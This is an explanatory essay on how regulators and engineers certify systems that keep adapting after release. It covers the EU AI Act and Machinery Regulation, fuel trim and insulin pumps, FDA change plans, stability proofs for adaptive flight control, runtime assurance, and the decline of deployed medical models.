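The EU's AI Act itself sets rules for continued learning. A high-risk AI system, such as software in many medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that, for systems that keep learning in service, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

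This comes close to the FDA's scheme, but outside scrutiny can be weaker. For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so no independent body has to agree that the list of permitted changes is sensible. For medical devices that already need outside assessment, an independent body would see the list.

Article 15(4) requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. This could happen with the intensive care alarm. If it sounds and a nurse treats the patient quickly enough to keep them stable, the record shows an alarm with no crisis after it, which looks like a false alarm. A system that retrained itself on such records would learn to stay silent in the cases where its alarms had helped most. Its score might improve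 if the test data came from the same records.

These duties do not apply yet. The original text set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It covers products from woodworking saws to industrial robots, including machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards that arise as the machine's behaviour evolves. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and space,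 and people must be able to correct it at all times. An independent body must assess any machine learning with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

A warehouse robot could therefore learn faster routes between shelves, but it could not learn to pass closer to people than the manufacturer's minimum distance. The manufacturer has to show that the robot keeps this distance on every route, but does not have to predict the routes. This is easier to show if a separate fixed program enforces the distance.

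### Products that already adjust themselves

Some mass-market products adapted within approved limits long before regulators wrote rules for approving changes in advance. Manufacturers don't submit a plan for each adjustment, because the approved design already includes the adjustment rule.

Petrol engines are the most familiar case. An engine's computer measures the incoming air and calculates how much fuel to inject. An oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the mixture had too much fuel or too little. The computer corrects the mixture at once, and if the same correction keeps being needed, it stores that correction as a percentage called the long-term fuel trim. For example, if a worn fuel pump delivers 8% less than it should, the trim settles at about +8% and the engine runs normally. This is runtime adaptation because the change lasts from one journey to the next.

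The manufacturer limits the trim, commonly to about 25% in either direction. California's rules on vehicle diagnostics, which federal rules largely adopt, require the system to detect a malfunction when the adaptive control "has used up all of the adjustment" that the manufacturer allows. The computer then stores a fault code and turns on the dashboard warning light, usually after the problem recurs on a second drive.

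The warning matters because adaptation hides faults. A driver will not notice that a pump has lost 8% of its output, or even 20%. Without a limit and a warning, the first symptom might be an engine that fails to start. Mechanics can also read the trim with a cheap scanner and see how far the engine has adapted long before it reaches the limit.

Automated insulin delivery adapts in a setting where mistakes can kill. In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first pump to automatically raise and lower a patient's background insulin. Every five minutes it sets the dose according to a glucose sensor under the skin, which is ordinary feedback. Each day it also uses data from the previous two to six days to re-estimate how much insulin the patient needs, which makes a lasting change to its dosing.

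The pump's automatic delivery has a maximum rate. If delivery stays at that rate for four hours, the pump sounds an alert and prompts the patient to do a finger-prick blood test, because the sensor may be wrong or the tube may have come loose. If the patient does not respond, the pump stops adapting and switches to a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes, then returns to the rates that the patient and doctor programmed.

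The evidence for approval came from pumps that were adapting. *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues, 2016) reports on 124 patients who used the pumps at home for three months. None had an episode of severe low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days. By the 3/n rule, that supports a claim of less than one episode per 4,130 days, or about 11 years of use by one patient. The trial tested the rule that produced the settings, in the kind of patients who would use the pumps, although it never tested any particular setting for long.

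Hours of use in a trial can count as evidence for an adjustment rule, not only for a single version of the system, if the trial exposes the rule to the same variety of conditions as real use. A three-month trial of 124 patients can plausibly do that for insulin dosing, but no trial could do it for an airliner's flight controller, because the important conditions there are rare forms of damage.

### Where results arrive soon enough

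Fuel trim and insulin delivery get prompt and fairly reliable feedback on each adjustment, which many AI devices lack. The oxygen sensor detects a bad fuel correction within seconds. A glucose sensor detects a bad insulin dose within an hour or two, and most dosing errors do no lasting harm in that time. The limit on adjustments therefore only has to contain the damage until the sensor detects the error.

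With software that looks for early cancer in images, it takes much longer to learn whether a result was right. If an update makes the software miss a few more small tumours, nobody may find out for a year or two, when patients come back with larger ones. A plan requires the manufacturer to test the update on old images with known outcomes. But those images came from older scanners and perhaps from different patients, which may be why the software needed the update. A plan for this kind of software depends almost entirely on the quality of the test before release.

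Such tests may not catch every fault. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were associated with 182 recall events, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Serious faults can therefore emerge soon after a device passes the FDA's own review, and a manufacturer that marks its own test is unlikely to catch more of them. The study was not about plans, so it does not show that updates under a plan are riskier than other updates.

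Monitoring after release can make up for some of this. The FDA expects manufacturers to watch adverse events and performance as they make changes, and the questions Innolitics transcribes include whether the company has criteria for rolling back an update. Rolling back is a safeguard for software that advises a doctor, but it is less useful for the damaged aircraft. Although the aircraft's controller gets a verdict on each new gain within a second or two, a bad gain could cause a crash before anyone restored the old one. Advance approval therefore needs a quick verdict and enough time to act on it.

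Flight control does not allow that much time, so a list of pre-approved changes would depend on the proofs that control engineers are trying to supply.

### When small changes add up

Suppose each update to the intensive care alarm may lower its sensitivity by up to 2 percentage points from the previous version. If every update loses the full 2 points, sensitivity falls from 90% to 88% after the first update, 86% after the second, and 70% after the tenth. Each update would pass its test, but no regulator would approve a direct drop from 90% to 70%.

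The obvious remedy is to compare each version with the original. Sensitivity can then never fall below 88%, however many updates there are. The FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the last modified version. The second comparison detects a sudden loss in a device that had previously improved. If updates had raised sensitivity to 95%, a drop to 89% would pass the comparison with the original but would still be a cause for concern.

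Comparison with the original works less well when tests are frequent, because some bad versions pass by chance. If a test passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, and a manufacturer tries 20 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A company that updates once a year would take 20 years to reach that risk, but a system that retrains every night could reach it in 20 nights.

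Feng, Emerson and Simon (2020), in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated automatic approval of this kind. Performance regularly deteriorated under simple policies that did not control the error rate over the whole series of updates. They called this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where a series of treatments, each only slightly worse than the last, can have the same effect. They also designed policies that limited bad approvals while still letting most good updates through. Those policies worked in a simple setting where the patients and the source of data stayed the same, which is not the case for a device that adapts because its patients are changing.

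Reusing test data causes a related problem. If a manufacturer tests version after version on the same 1,000 episodes and keeps whichever scores best, it gradually selects for the peculiarities of those episodes. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. The most direct solution would be to collect fresh test data for each version, but that is expensive, and it would be impossible with an update every night.

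Averages can also hide a change in who benefits. Suppose that a tenth of patients have a rare heart condition, and that over several updates the alarm's sensitivity for them falls from 90% to 75%, while for everyone else it rises from 90% to 91%. Overall sensitivity is then 89.4%, well within the margin. The FDA asks which high-risk groups need separate evaluation, so a good plan would catch such a decline, but only in groups that the manufacturer thought to name.

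The original version may also stop being the standard for comparison. Many US devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a plan, the FDA requires comparison with the version that existed before any changes were made under it. This stops competitors from comparing their devices with an updated version that the agency has never reviewed. But if the predicate's manufacturer later submits the updated device and the FDA clears it, that version can also become a predicate. The agency does not intend to re-examine whether the earlier changes made under the plan were adequate, although it does want to understand how the device now performs. A reviewer could notice at that point how much the device has changed in total, and would need to, because later devices may be compared with the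 new version.

Fuel trim largely avoids these difficulties. The computer measures the trim from the factory setting, so small corrections cannot add up to more than the 25% limit, and a single number shows how much further the trim can go. The insulin pump is a harder case because it recalculates its maximum rate as its estimate of the patient's needs changes. A patient whose needs grow over several years should have a higher maximum, but the same recalculation could also raise the maximum if the patient repeatedly took extra insulin to make up for a faulty tube.

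A neural network has no equivalent of the trim percentage. It may have millions of weights, and how far they have moved is a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed. As a rough substitute, regulators could ask the manufacturer to set aside a fixed collection of cases, never use it for training or for choosing between versions, and report how many decisions differ from those of the original device. If each update altered 1% of decisions and the changes did not cancel out, about 10% of decisions would differ after ten updates. The regulator could set a total at which the manufacturer has to apply again. The count would include improvements as well as errors, and it would miss any changes that affect only kinds of patient missing from the collection.

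## The case for certifying the adaptation mechanism

An adaptive controller sets all of its gains using an adjustment rule called the adaptive law. The law is ordinary code that does not change in service, so reviewers can read it, trace it to a requirement and put it under configuration control. Many control engineers therefore want regulators to approve the law itself, given a proof that covers every gain it could produce. In their view, such a proof would make it unnecessary to test every gain.

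Such a proof would address the certifiers' argument about versions, because it would hold for all the versions at once. Its weakness is the assumption that the machine matches a mathematical model, since adaptation is most valuable when the machine no longer matches it.

### A proof that covers every gain

The proof is easiest to follow for a machine that changes continuously instead of in steps. Let x be the error, for example the number of degrees by which an aircraft's nose is too high, and let u be the correction. Suppose that

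dx/dt = ax + u,

where dx/dt is the rate at which the error changes. The number a describes what the aircraft does with no correction. If a is 1, any error grows about 2.7-fold every second. Damage could alter a, so assume that the engineers do not know it.

The controller applies u = −kx, which gives dx/dt = (a − k)x. The error shrinks whenever the gain k is larger than a. Since the engineers do not know how large that is, they have the controller raise k for as long as there is an error:

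dk/dt = gx²,

where g is a fixed positive number that sets the speed of adaptation.

To prove that this works, engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity, similar to energy, that measures how far the whole system is from rest, and they show that it can never increase. A suitable choice here is

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g),

where k* is any fixed number larger than a. It appears only in the proof and plays no part in the controller. The rate of change of V has one term from the error and one from the gain:

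dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x².

The gain k has cancelled out. Because k* is larger than a, dV/dt is never positive, so V never exceeds its starting value, and this limits both the error and the gain. The error must also die away, because if it persisted, k would eventually exceed its limit.

With a = 1, g = 1, an initial error of 1 degree and a gain k that starts at zero, the error first grows to 1.41 degrees because k is still too small. The error then shrinks to zero, and k settles at 2.41. The same few lines of algebra also work for a = 5 or a = 50.

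### Noise and slow actuators

The proof assumes a perfect sensor. Suppose the real one adds a rapid jitter with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.05 degrees. The controller squares the error plus the jitter, so k rises even when the aircraft is exactly on target. With g = 1, k rises by about 0.0025 per second, or 9 per hour, and the law contains no term that could lower it.

In the model, a high gain is harmless, since every k above a is stable. But real control surfaces take time to move. Suppose that the correction passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, meaning that each stage covers about 63% of the distance to a new command in that time. With a = 1, the motions of the loop then follow e^(st), where s is a solution of

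s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0.

Engineers can use the Routh test to check whether all these motions die away. For a cubic like this one, the motions die away exactly when every coefficient is positive and the product of the middle two (19 × 80) exceeds the last. The loop is therefore stable only if k lies between 1 and 16.2.

The jitter would push the gain k from 2.41 to above 16.2 in about an hour and a half. The flight would look normal until then, when the nose would begin to swing up and down. The swings would add to the measured error, making k climb faster. This is the parameter drift that Nguyen describes, and the proof did not predict it because the model included neither the jitter nor the lags.

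### Rohrs's counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had published stability proofs for a family of adaptive laws. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all the proofs relied on the same assumption, that engineers know the basic structure of the plant, in effect how many stages of lag lie between a command and its result. No one knows this exactly for a real machine, because every machine has fast internal motions that its model leaves out.

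Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple plant whose designers had left a fast, heavily damped part out of their model. When the command oscillated about 2.6 times a second, the response ran half a cycle late, so each correction pushed the wrong way and the system became unstable. A similar command at half that frequency did not make it unstable.

The second group of tests was more troubling, because designers can restrict commands but not disturbances. With a constant command and a small, slower oscillation added to the output, the plant seemed to settle while one of the gains drifted steadily, until the system became unstable. Even a constant disturbance eventually had the same effect. Making the disturbance smaller only delayed the instability, and the time it took was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. The worked example follows the same rule, so halving the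 jitter would lengthen the time from an hour and a half to about six hours.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods unless someone could eliminate this reaction to disturbances. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal under the same title, an editor noted that it had prompted years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He lists it among several failures that researchers had to explain and remedy before anyone could trust the technology.

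Drift is only one way an adaptive controller can lose stability. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* identifies five, including adapting too fast, and gives conditions under which a modified adaptive law avoids them all. The guarantee holds for a large region of starting conditions, but not for all of them.

### Caps, dead zones and leakage

The simplest repair is to cap the gain. Suppose the controller in the worked example is not allowed to raise k above 10. Since k can only rise, it must settle at or below 10, and with a = 1 every gain between 1 and 10 is stable. The jitter can still push k up to the cap.

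The cap of 10 is safe only for some values of a, however, and a was the number that engineers did not know. The Routh test gives these ranges for the same two lags:

| Value of a | Gains that keep the loop stable | Is a cap of 10 safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 16.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 to 12.8 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 to 9.8 | No |
| 4 | 4 to 7.2 | No |
| 5 | None | No |

The cap works for any a below about 2.9, but this also depends on the actuators. If damage doubled each lag to 0.2 seconds, the upper limit for a = 1 would fall from 16.2 to 6.4, and a cap of 10 would be too high. The original proof needed no limit on a. The repaired controller can cope with noise and lag, but its designers have to know the worst-case plant in advance.

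In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues capped the gain in Rohrs's example, a technique called projection. They proved that the error and the gain stay bounded for any bounded command, if engineers know a limit on *a* and the hidden dynamics meet certain conditions. They then simulated the command that had destabilised Rohrs's system. The system became unstable again without a cap but remained stable with a cap of 16.7, where the gain climbed for 23 minutes and then stayed close to the cap.

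A bounded error can still be very large, though. The proof includes a formula for the largest possible error while the gain is at the cap. With Hussain and colleagues' numbers, this bound is more than 20 million times the largest command. The true error may be far smaller, but a bound that large is no use to a regulator who wants verifiable predictability.

Choosing the cap is also partly guesswork. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that a cap prevented drift in experiments but that there was no well-defined procedure for setting it.

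A sceptic could reasonably object that the controller in the worked example doesn't need to adapt. If a gain of 10 is safe for every plant the designers expect, they could install it permanently and skip the proof. A high fixed gain would turn more of the sensor's jitter into movement of the control surfaces, but it would keep the aircraft stable.

The objection fails when no single gain works for every condition. Suppose that the simplified autopilot has to remove at least half of the error at every step. On the intact wing, K must then lie between 0.5 and 1.5. On the damaged wing, where the ailerons have a fifth of their normal effect, it must lie between 2.5 and 7.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the controller has to adapt. But a cap high enough for the damaged wing also permits gains that make the intact aircraft unstable. Caps therefore give weaker guarantees when adaptation is most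 needed, and engineers would also have to prove that the controller always sets the right gain for the wing's condition.

Another common repair is a dead zone, in which the controller stops adapting whenever the measured error is smaller than some threshold, such as 0.2 degrees. Jitter that never exceeds 0.2 degrees then cannot move the gain when the aircraft is on target. But the controller also no longer raises its gain to remove errors below that size. The designers also need to know how noisy the sensor can become, because the drift starts again if the sensor deteriorates until the jitter often reaches 0.3 degrees.

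Leakage avoids the need for a known limit by adding a term that constantly pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = gx² − ck,

where c is a small positive number. Drift can no longer build up indefinitely. But when the error is small the gain leaks away until the aircraft is barely stable. With a = 1, g = 1 and c = 0.01, the worked example without lags or jitter settles at a gain of exactly 1 and a permanent error of 0.1 degrees. The original law would have removed that error completely.

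### Recent laws that need fewer assumptions

Control theorists are still trying to reduce what designers have to know. In *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) review the standard repairs. They find that when disturbances and unknown parameters have no known size limit, none of the repairs can bring the error down to a level the designer chooses while preventing drift. A cap needs a known bound, and a dead zone on its own works only when the disturbances and initial errors are limited.

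Karafyllis and Krstic's method combines a dead zone with damping that grows stronger as the gain rises. The controller adjusts one gain, and only while a measure of the error exceeds a level the designer sets. At first, a large disturbance keeps the error above that level, so the gain rises. The higher gain suppresses the effect of the disturbance until the error falls inside the dead zone, where adaptation stops. Karafyllis and Krstic prove that the error ends up at or below the chosen level and that the gain stops growing, however large the disturbance.

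The method still requires engineers to know in which direction each control acts. The unknown forces must also enter the system where the controls could, in principle, cancel them. The two actuator lags in the worked example break this condition because they delay the correction to the aircraft. The proof covers disturbances to the plant but not to the sensor, so sensor jitter large enough to keep the measured error outside the dead zone could still drive the gain up.

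The more serious difficulty for a certifier is that the proof guarantees a finite gain without giving its value. The formula for the limit contains the sizes of the disturbance and the unknown parameters, which the designers do not know. An engineer who must keep k below 16.2 can use the formula only if the designers have bounds on those sizes, and the method was meant to remove the need for that kind of assumption.

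*Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) extends the approach to plants with internal motions the controller cannot measure. It again finds no drift in the gain, however large the disturbance. This answers part of Rohrs's objection, but only for unmeasured motions whose effects enter through the same channel as the control.

### What a stability proof leaves open

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), Stephen Jacklin of NASA's Ames Research Center compared adaptive control with DO-178B, the software standard that preceded DO-178C. He listed 25 things that a developer must supply and judged 19 of them no more difficult for adaptive software. The other six include the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. A developer can write all of these documents, but neither the developer nor the regulator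 can easily tell whether they are good enough, because there is no certified adaptive controller to compare them with.

Jacklin's main criticism of Lyapunov proofs is that they do not show how fast a system recovers. In the worked example, if the engineers choose g = 0.01 instead of 1, the proof is just as valid, but the error grows from 1 degree to 10 before it starts to shrink. An aircraft could break up while behaving as the theorem predicts. If they choose g = 100, the error barely grows, but even in the model without lags the gain settles at about 11, which uses up much of the room below 16.2. Jacklin reports that high adaptation speeds often cause rapid oscillation, especially with noisy sensors, and that engineers find acceptable values by trial and error in simulation.

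Once an adaptive controller has nearly removed the error, the remaining signal is mostly noise. An algorithm that keeps estimating the plant from that signal will fit the noise and may diverge. Engineers can add a dead zone, which switches learning off when the error is small, or they can keep the data informative by moving the controls slightly, which makes the flight less steady. Jacklin considers such fixes hard to verify mathematically but fairly easy to assess in simulation.

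Simulation cannot cover every case either. Trying five values for each of ten parameters takes nearly ten million runs, and a real aircraft has more than ten parameters. NASA's researchers have therefore developed software that searches for the combinations most likely to cause instability. This finds faults more quickly, but it cannot prove that there are none.

Like Nguyen, Jacklin notes that adaptive controllers lack the usual stability margins, which lose their meaning when the gain keeps changing. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, gives a way to calculate margins for adaptive systems. The method works only for linear plants that do not change over time and whose internal variables can all be measured, and a damaged aircraft may meet neither condition.

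Aircraft makers often protect a critical function by calculating it in two different ways and comparing the results. Two adaptive controllers of different design could both work correctly and still steer the aircraft along different paths to the same end, so a disagreement between them would not show that either was faulty.

Jacklin thinks it quite possible that Lyapunov analysis will never give regulators the assurance they need, partly because few engineers outside the field can follow the proofs. He thinks developers could either narrow what the adaptive controller has to do until they can specify and test it, or add software that checks the controller's health during flight.

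### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance checks an adaptive controller in flight. Engineers leave the controller itself unverified and instead verify three simpler parts: a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study for NASA, describes how to design such a system.

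The worked example shows the steps, leaving out the lags for simplicity. The engineers begin with the backup, which might be a fixed controller with k = 3, verified to the level the function requires. They then work out its recoverable set, the states from which it can bring the aircraft back to safety. Control surfaces have a limited range, so suppose u cannot exceed 5 in either direction. With a = 1 and full correction, dx/dt = x − 5, which is negative only if x is below 5. The backup can therefore recover only from errors smaller than 5 degrees.

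The switching condition has to leave time to act. Suppose the monitor and switch together take 0.1 seconds, and during this time the adaptive controller applies full correction in the wrong direction. An error of 4.05 degrees would then grow to 5. The engineers might set the limit at 4 degrees, or a little lower to allow for sensor jitter.

During flight, the monitor checks many times a second whether the error has reached the limit of 4 degrees. While the error is below the limit, the adaptive controller's output goes to the control surfaces. If the error reaches the limit, the switch disconnects the adaptive controller and the backup takes over. The backup only has to be safe, so it may fly the aircraft less efficiently.

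None of this depends on the adaptive controller's current gains or how it arrived at them. The monitor, switch and backup stay the same, so the evidence about them remains valid even if the controller changes every second. This is the most direct answer to the certifiers' argument about versions.

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, devised by the computer scientist Lui Sha. A real aircraft has many interacting variables, so its recoverable set is a complicated shape rather than a single range. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, explains that a Simplex monitor can instead track a Lyapunov function and treat a chosen value of it as a guardrail. When the system reaches the guardrail, the certified controller takes over. The monitor therefore uses the proof technique from the worked example as a check during flight, and applies it to the fixed backup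 controller, whose behaviour engineers can analyse.

The industry already has a standard for this approach. The standards body ASTM published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017, then extended it to aircraft systems more generally in a 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The revision sets out an architecture for using functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including commercial off-the-shelf products. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", the usual practice of verifying everything before use. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include engineers from Boeing and the FAA, have explained the reasoning behind the revision. The FAA engineers' involvement suggests that the regulator is somewhat open to the idea, although an industry standard is not regulatory approval.

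### NASA's worked study

Peterson and colleagues tested the concept on paper, using an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and is based on an Uber reference design. They compared two ways of certifying its flight and propulsion controls, including an automatic landing function. In the conventional approach, the developers fully verify the advanced landing software. In the alternative, they develop that software to a low assurance level, and a verified monitor can switch control to simpler software that a trained pilot uses to fly the aircraft.

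The initial saving was small. The conventional version required 880 software assurance activities, and the version with runtime assurance required 848, a reduction of less than 4%. At a higher level of confidence, the totals were 1,024 and 983. The developers saved work on the advanced software but had to build and verify the monitor and switch.

The larger benefit comes when the manufacturer later improves the landing software, because it does not have to verify the monitor and backup again. Peterson and colleagues estimate that an update could need up to seven times fewer activities. An adaptive controller in effect updates itself continuously, so it would gain the most from an arrangement in which updates need little new evidence.

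These counts leave out the work of defining the monitor's boundaries, which Peterson and colleagues expect to take substantial effort but did not measure. They call for research into how to show that the boundaries are right for a given aircraft. An error in the boundaries would undermine the design, because the monitor would let the adaptive controller fly the aircraft into a state from which the backup could not recover.

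The backup in this study also relies on the pilot's skill, so it suits the early years of an air taxi service that employs experienced pilots. A later service with minimally trained pilots would need a different backup that flies the aircraft without expert help.

European manufacturers might not benefit much at present, because EASA's draft guidance would not let them justify a lower assurance level for a learned component by surrounding it with a monitor and a backup.

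### When no safe backup exists

Suppose damage raises a from 1 to 2 in the worked example. At full correction, dx/dt = 2x − 5, so the backup can now recover only from errors smaller than 2.5 degrees. But the monitor still switches to the backup only when the error reaches 4 degrees. By then, even full correction cannot stop the error from growing, so the backup cannot save the aircraft.

The engineers could set the limit at 1.5 degrees to allow for this damage and the 0.1-second switching delay. The monitor would then interrupt the adaptive controller more often on an undamaged aircraft, and worse damage could shrink the recoverable set further. In the extreme case, the set is empty because no fixed controller designed for the undamaged aircraft can fly the damaged one. If the adaptive controller could have flown it, switching to the backup would cause a crash that adaptation might have prevented.

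Runtime assurance protects an undamaged aircraft from a faulty adaptive controller, but it cannot be used to certify that the controller can save a damaged aircraft, because the safety argument depends entirely on the backup controller.

Peterson and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a certified fixed controller normally flies the aircraft, and an adaptive controller takes over as a last resort if damage exceeds what the fixed one can handle. The aircraft would already meet its safety requirements without the adaptive controller, which might therefore count as optional safety equipment under an FAA policy. But the decision to switch becomes critical, because a false alarm would put unverified software in control of a sound aircraft, and the adaptive controller would be useless if the system failed to detect the damage.

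In Rushby's view, engineers cannot solve this switching problem, because nobody could certify an automatic switch to the adaptive controller and pilots would never use a manual one. A designer could avoid the switch by having a single adaptive controller fly all the time and certifying its behaviour only for the undamaged aircraft. But the designer would again face all the difficulties of proving an adaptive controller safe in ordinary flight, where a mistake would endanger an undamaged aircraft.

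### Stating which damage an approval covers

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, accepts much of the case for proofs. He attributes a fatal X-15 accident to adaptive control, but thinks advanced control theory could overcome two of the main obstacles to certification. One is that the adaptation and the ordinary controller may interfere with each other. The other is that engineers cannot check stability against a model the system learns only in flight.

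Rushby's strongest objection is that it is "almost impossible to state useful damage assumptions". Any approval for damaged aircraft must rest on assumptions about the kind and extent of the damage. Certification within those assumptions is in principle a standard problem, but outside them engineers can offer only weak evidence, such as simulations in which the controller happened to work.

Rushby considers two candidates for the assumption about damage. The first is the loss of any part of any one flight surface. But a piece that has come off cleanly affects the aircraft differently from one that is still attached and flapping. In the worked example, a clean break might change only the value of a, while a flapping piece could add a new motion, for which the equation has no term. The second candidate is the failure of any one actuator. This is precise enough to certify, but Rushby thinks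 manufacturers would do better to add redundancy, so that a single failure no longer matters. He concludes that the assumption may as well be that the aircraft is undamaged.

His objection concerns useful damage assumptions, and a manufacturer could still get approval for a narrow claim. It might show that the controller stays stable when *a* is between 0 and 2.5 and lags are no longer than 0.1 seconds. This claim is clear and engineers could check the proof, but it is hard to translate into physical terms. Neither the regulator nor the airline could easily tell whether *a* would stay below 2.5 if the aircraft lost two metres of wingtip, and the pilot could not measure *a* after a collision. Such a claim is easier to use for wear, since engineers can measure how much an ageing actuator has slowed and replace it before it reaches the limit.

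Rushby suggests a proof in two halves that could support this narrower kind of approval. Engineers first show that the ordinary controller keeps the aircraft stable as long as the adaptation makes only small adjustments. They then show that the adjustments stay small as long as the ordinary controller is working well. He reports that his colleague Ashish Tiwari has used software to verify properties of one type of adaptive controller with Lyapunov functions. A monitor could also enforce the limit on adjustments during normal flight, though Rushby would allow the monitor to be switched off in an emergency when the pilot has nothing to lose.

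Even a complete proof about the control algorithm would not be enough to satisfy the software standard, DO-178C, which also requires evidence that the code implements its requirements exactly. Wilkinson and colleagues examined a sample adaptive controller against every objective in the standard and concluded that verification might need additional system-level objectives. A manufacturer would have to specify at that level what the controller may learn, how fast and within what limits, before programming began.

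Rushby thinks adaptive control is best used in ordinary flight. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of scheduled gains, and engineers must certify each set and the transitions between them. With a Simplex design, they could certify a few crude controllers that are safe but inefficient, and let an adaptive controller fine-tune the aircraft within the limits those controllers protect. The manufacturer would save on certification, and the airline might save fuel. If the adaptation went wrong, the aircraft would still be intact, so a controller verified for the intact aircraft would take over.

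## The case that safety itself requires adaptation

Some engineers and AI researchers reject the assumption that adaptation is the hazard and fixed behaviour the safe default. Certifiers, medical regulators and control engineers all share that assumption, though they disagree about how to control adaptation. A fixed system behaves as it did in its tests only while its hardware and surroundings stay the same. Over decades both will change, so freezing the software removes the risk of a bad adjustment but adds the risk that the settings no longer suit them. Nguyen quotes an aerospace roadmap that calls adaptability "a fundamental requirement of autonomous systems", though because of the capabilities it enables rather than for safety.

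### An actuator that wears out

Suppose that an aircraft's pitch error x follows

dx/dt = x + bu,

where u is the correction and b is the effectiveness of the actuator, the motor that moves the control surface. When the aircraft is new, b is 1. The controller is fixed at u = −3x, which gives

dx/dt = (1 − 3b)x.

The error decays to zero as long as 3b is greater than 1. If the actuator loses 5% of its remaining effectiveness every year, then b = 0.95^t after t years.

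| Years in service | b | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Halves every 0.35 seconds |
| 10 | 0.60 | Halves every 0.87 seconds |
| 20 | 0.36 | Halves every 9 seconds |
| 22 | 0.32 | Doubles every 24 seconds |
| 25 | 0.28 | Doubles every 4 seconds |

The loop becomes unstable after about 21 years, when b falls below one third, even though the software is still exactly what the regulator approved. An adaptive controller that raised its gain whenever errors persisted could keep the aircraft stable well beyond that point.

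### A stronger fixed design

The designers could instead have chosen a higher gain at the start. With u = −10x, the loop stays stable until b falls below 0.1, which takes about 45 years, and each doubling of the gain adds 13.5 years. Engineers call this robust design, which means choosing one fixed setting that works across a wide range of conditions. It can replace some adaptation without requiring anyone to certify a learning mechanism.

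The disadvantages are greatest when the aircraft is new. A gain of 10 turns sensor noise into control movements more than three times as large as a gain of 3 does. It also leaves less margin against lag. With the two actuator lags described earlier, the loop becomes unstable above a gain of about 16, so a gain of 3 could increase about fivefold before the loop became unstable, but a gain of 10 could increase only 1.6 times. The designers also have to guess the rate of wear. If the actuator loses 8% a year instead of 5%, the gain of 10 lasts 28 years.

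Maintenance may be better than either a higher gain or adaptation. If the airline replaces the actuator every ten years, b never falls below 0.6 and the original gain of 3 remains adequate. Replacement also keeps the machine close to the condition in which engineers tested it. This works for parts that wear out, but not for changes in the environment.

Adaptation also has a limit that the stability calculation leaves out. If u cannot exceed 5 in either direction, as in the runtime assurance example, the aircraft can recover only from errors smaller than 5b degrees. Whatever the gain, that limit is 5 degrees when the aircraft is new and 1.7 degrees after 21 years. Like fuel trim, an adaptive controller would hide the wear, so it too would need a limit and a warning light. Without them, the wear would stay hidden until a strong gust exposed it.

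Designers often combine fixed and adaptive control. The adaptive flight controllers that Nguyen describes have a robust fixed controller and an adaptive part that adds corrections. Bounding the adaptive part makes the system more robust but less accurate in following commands. Nguyen accepts the need for adaptation but warns that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all".

### How fast deployed models lose accuracy

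The 5% rate of wear is invented, but researchers have measured how predictive models decline in use. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without any changes to the models or their alarm thresholds, and all four got worse. One measure was how often a system gave a higher risk score to a patient who went on to have the predicted outcome than to one who did not, where guessing would score 50%. This fell from 82% to 78% for a system that predicts deterioration on hospital wards, and from 86% to 79% for one that uses scans. The smallest decline was from 84% to 82%.

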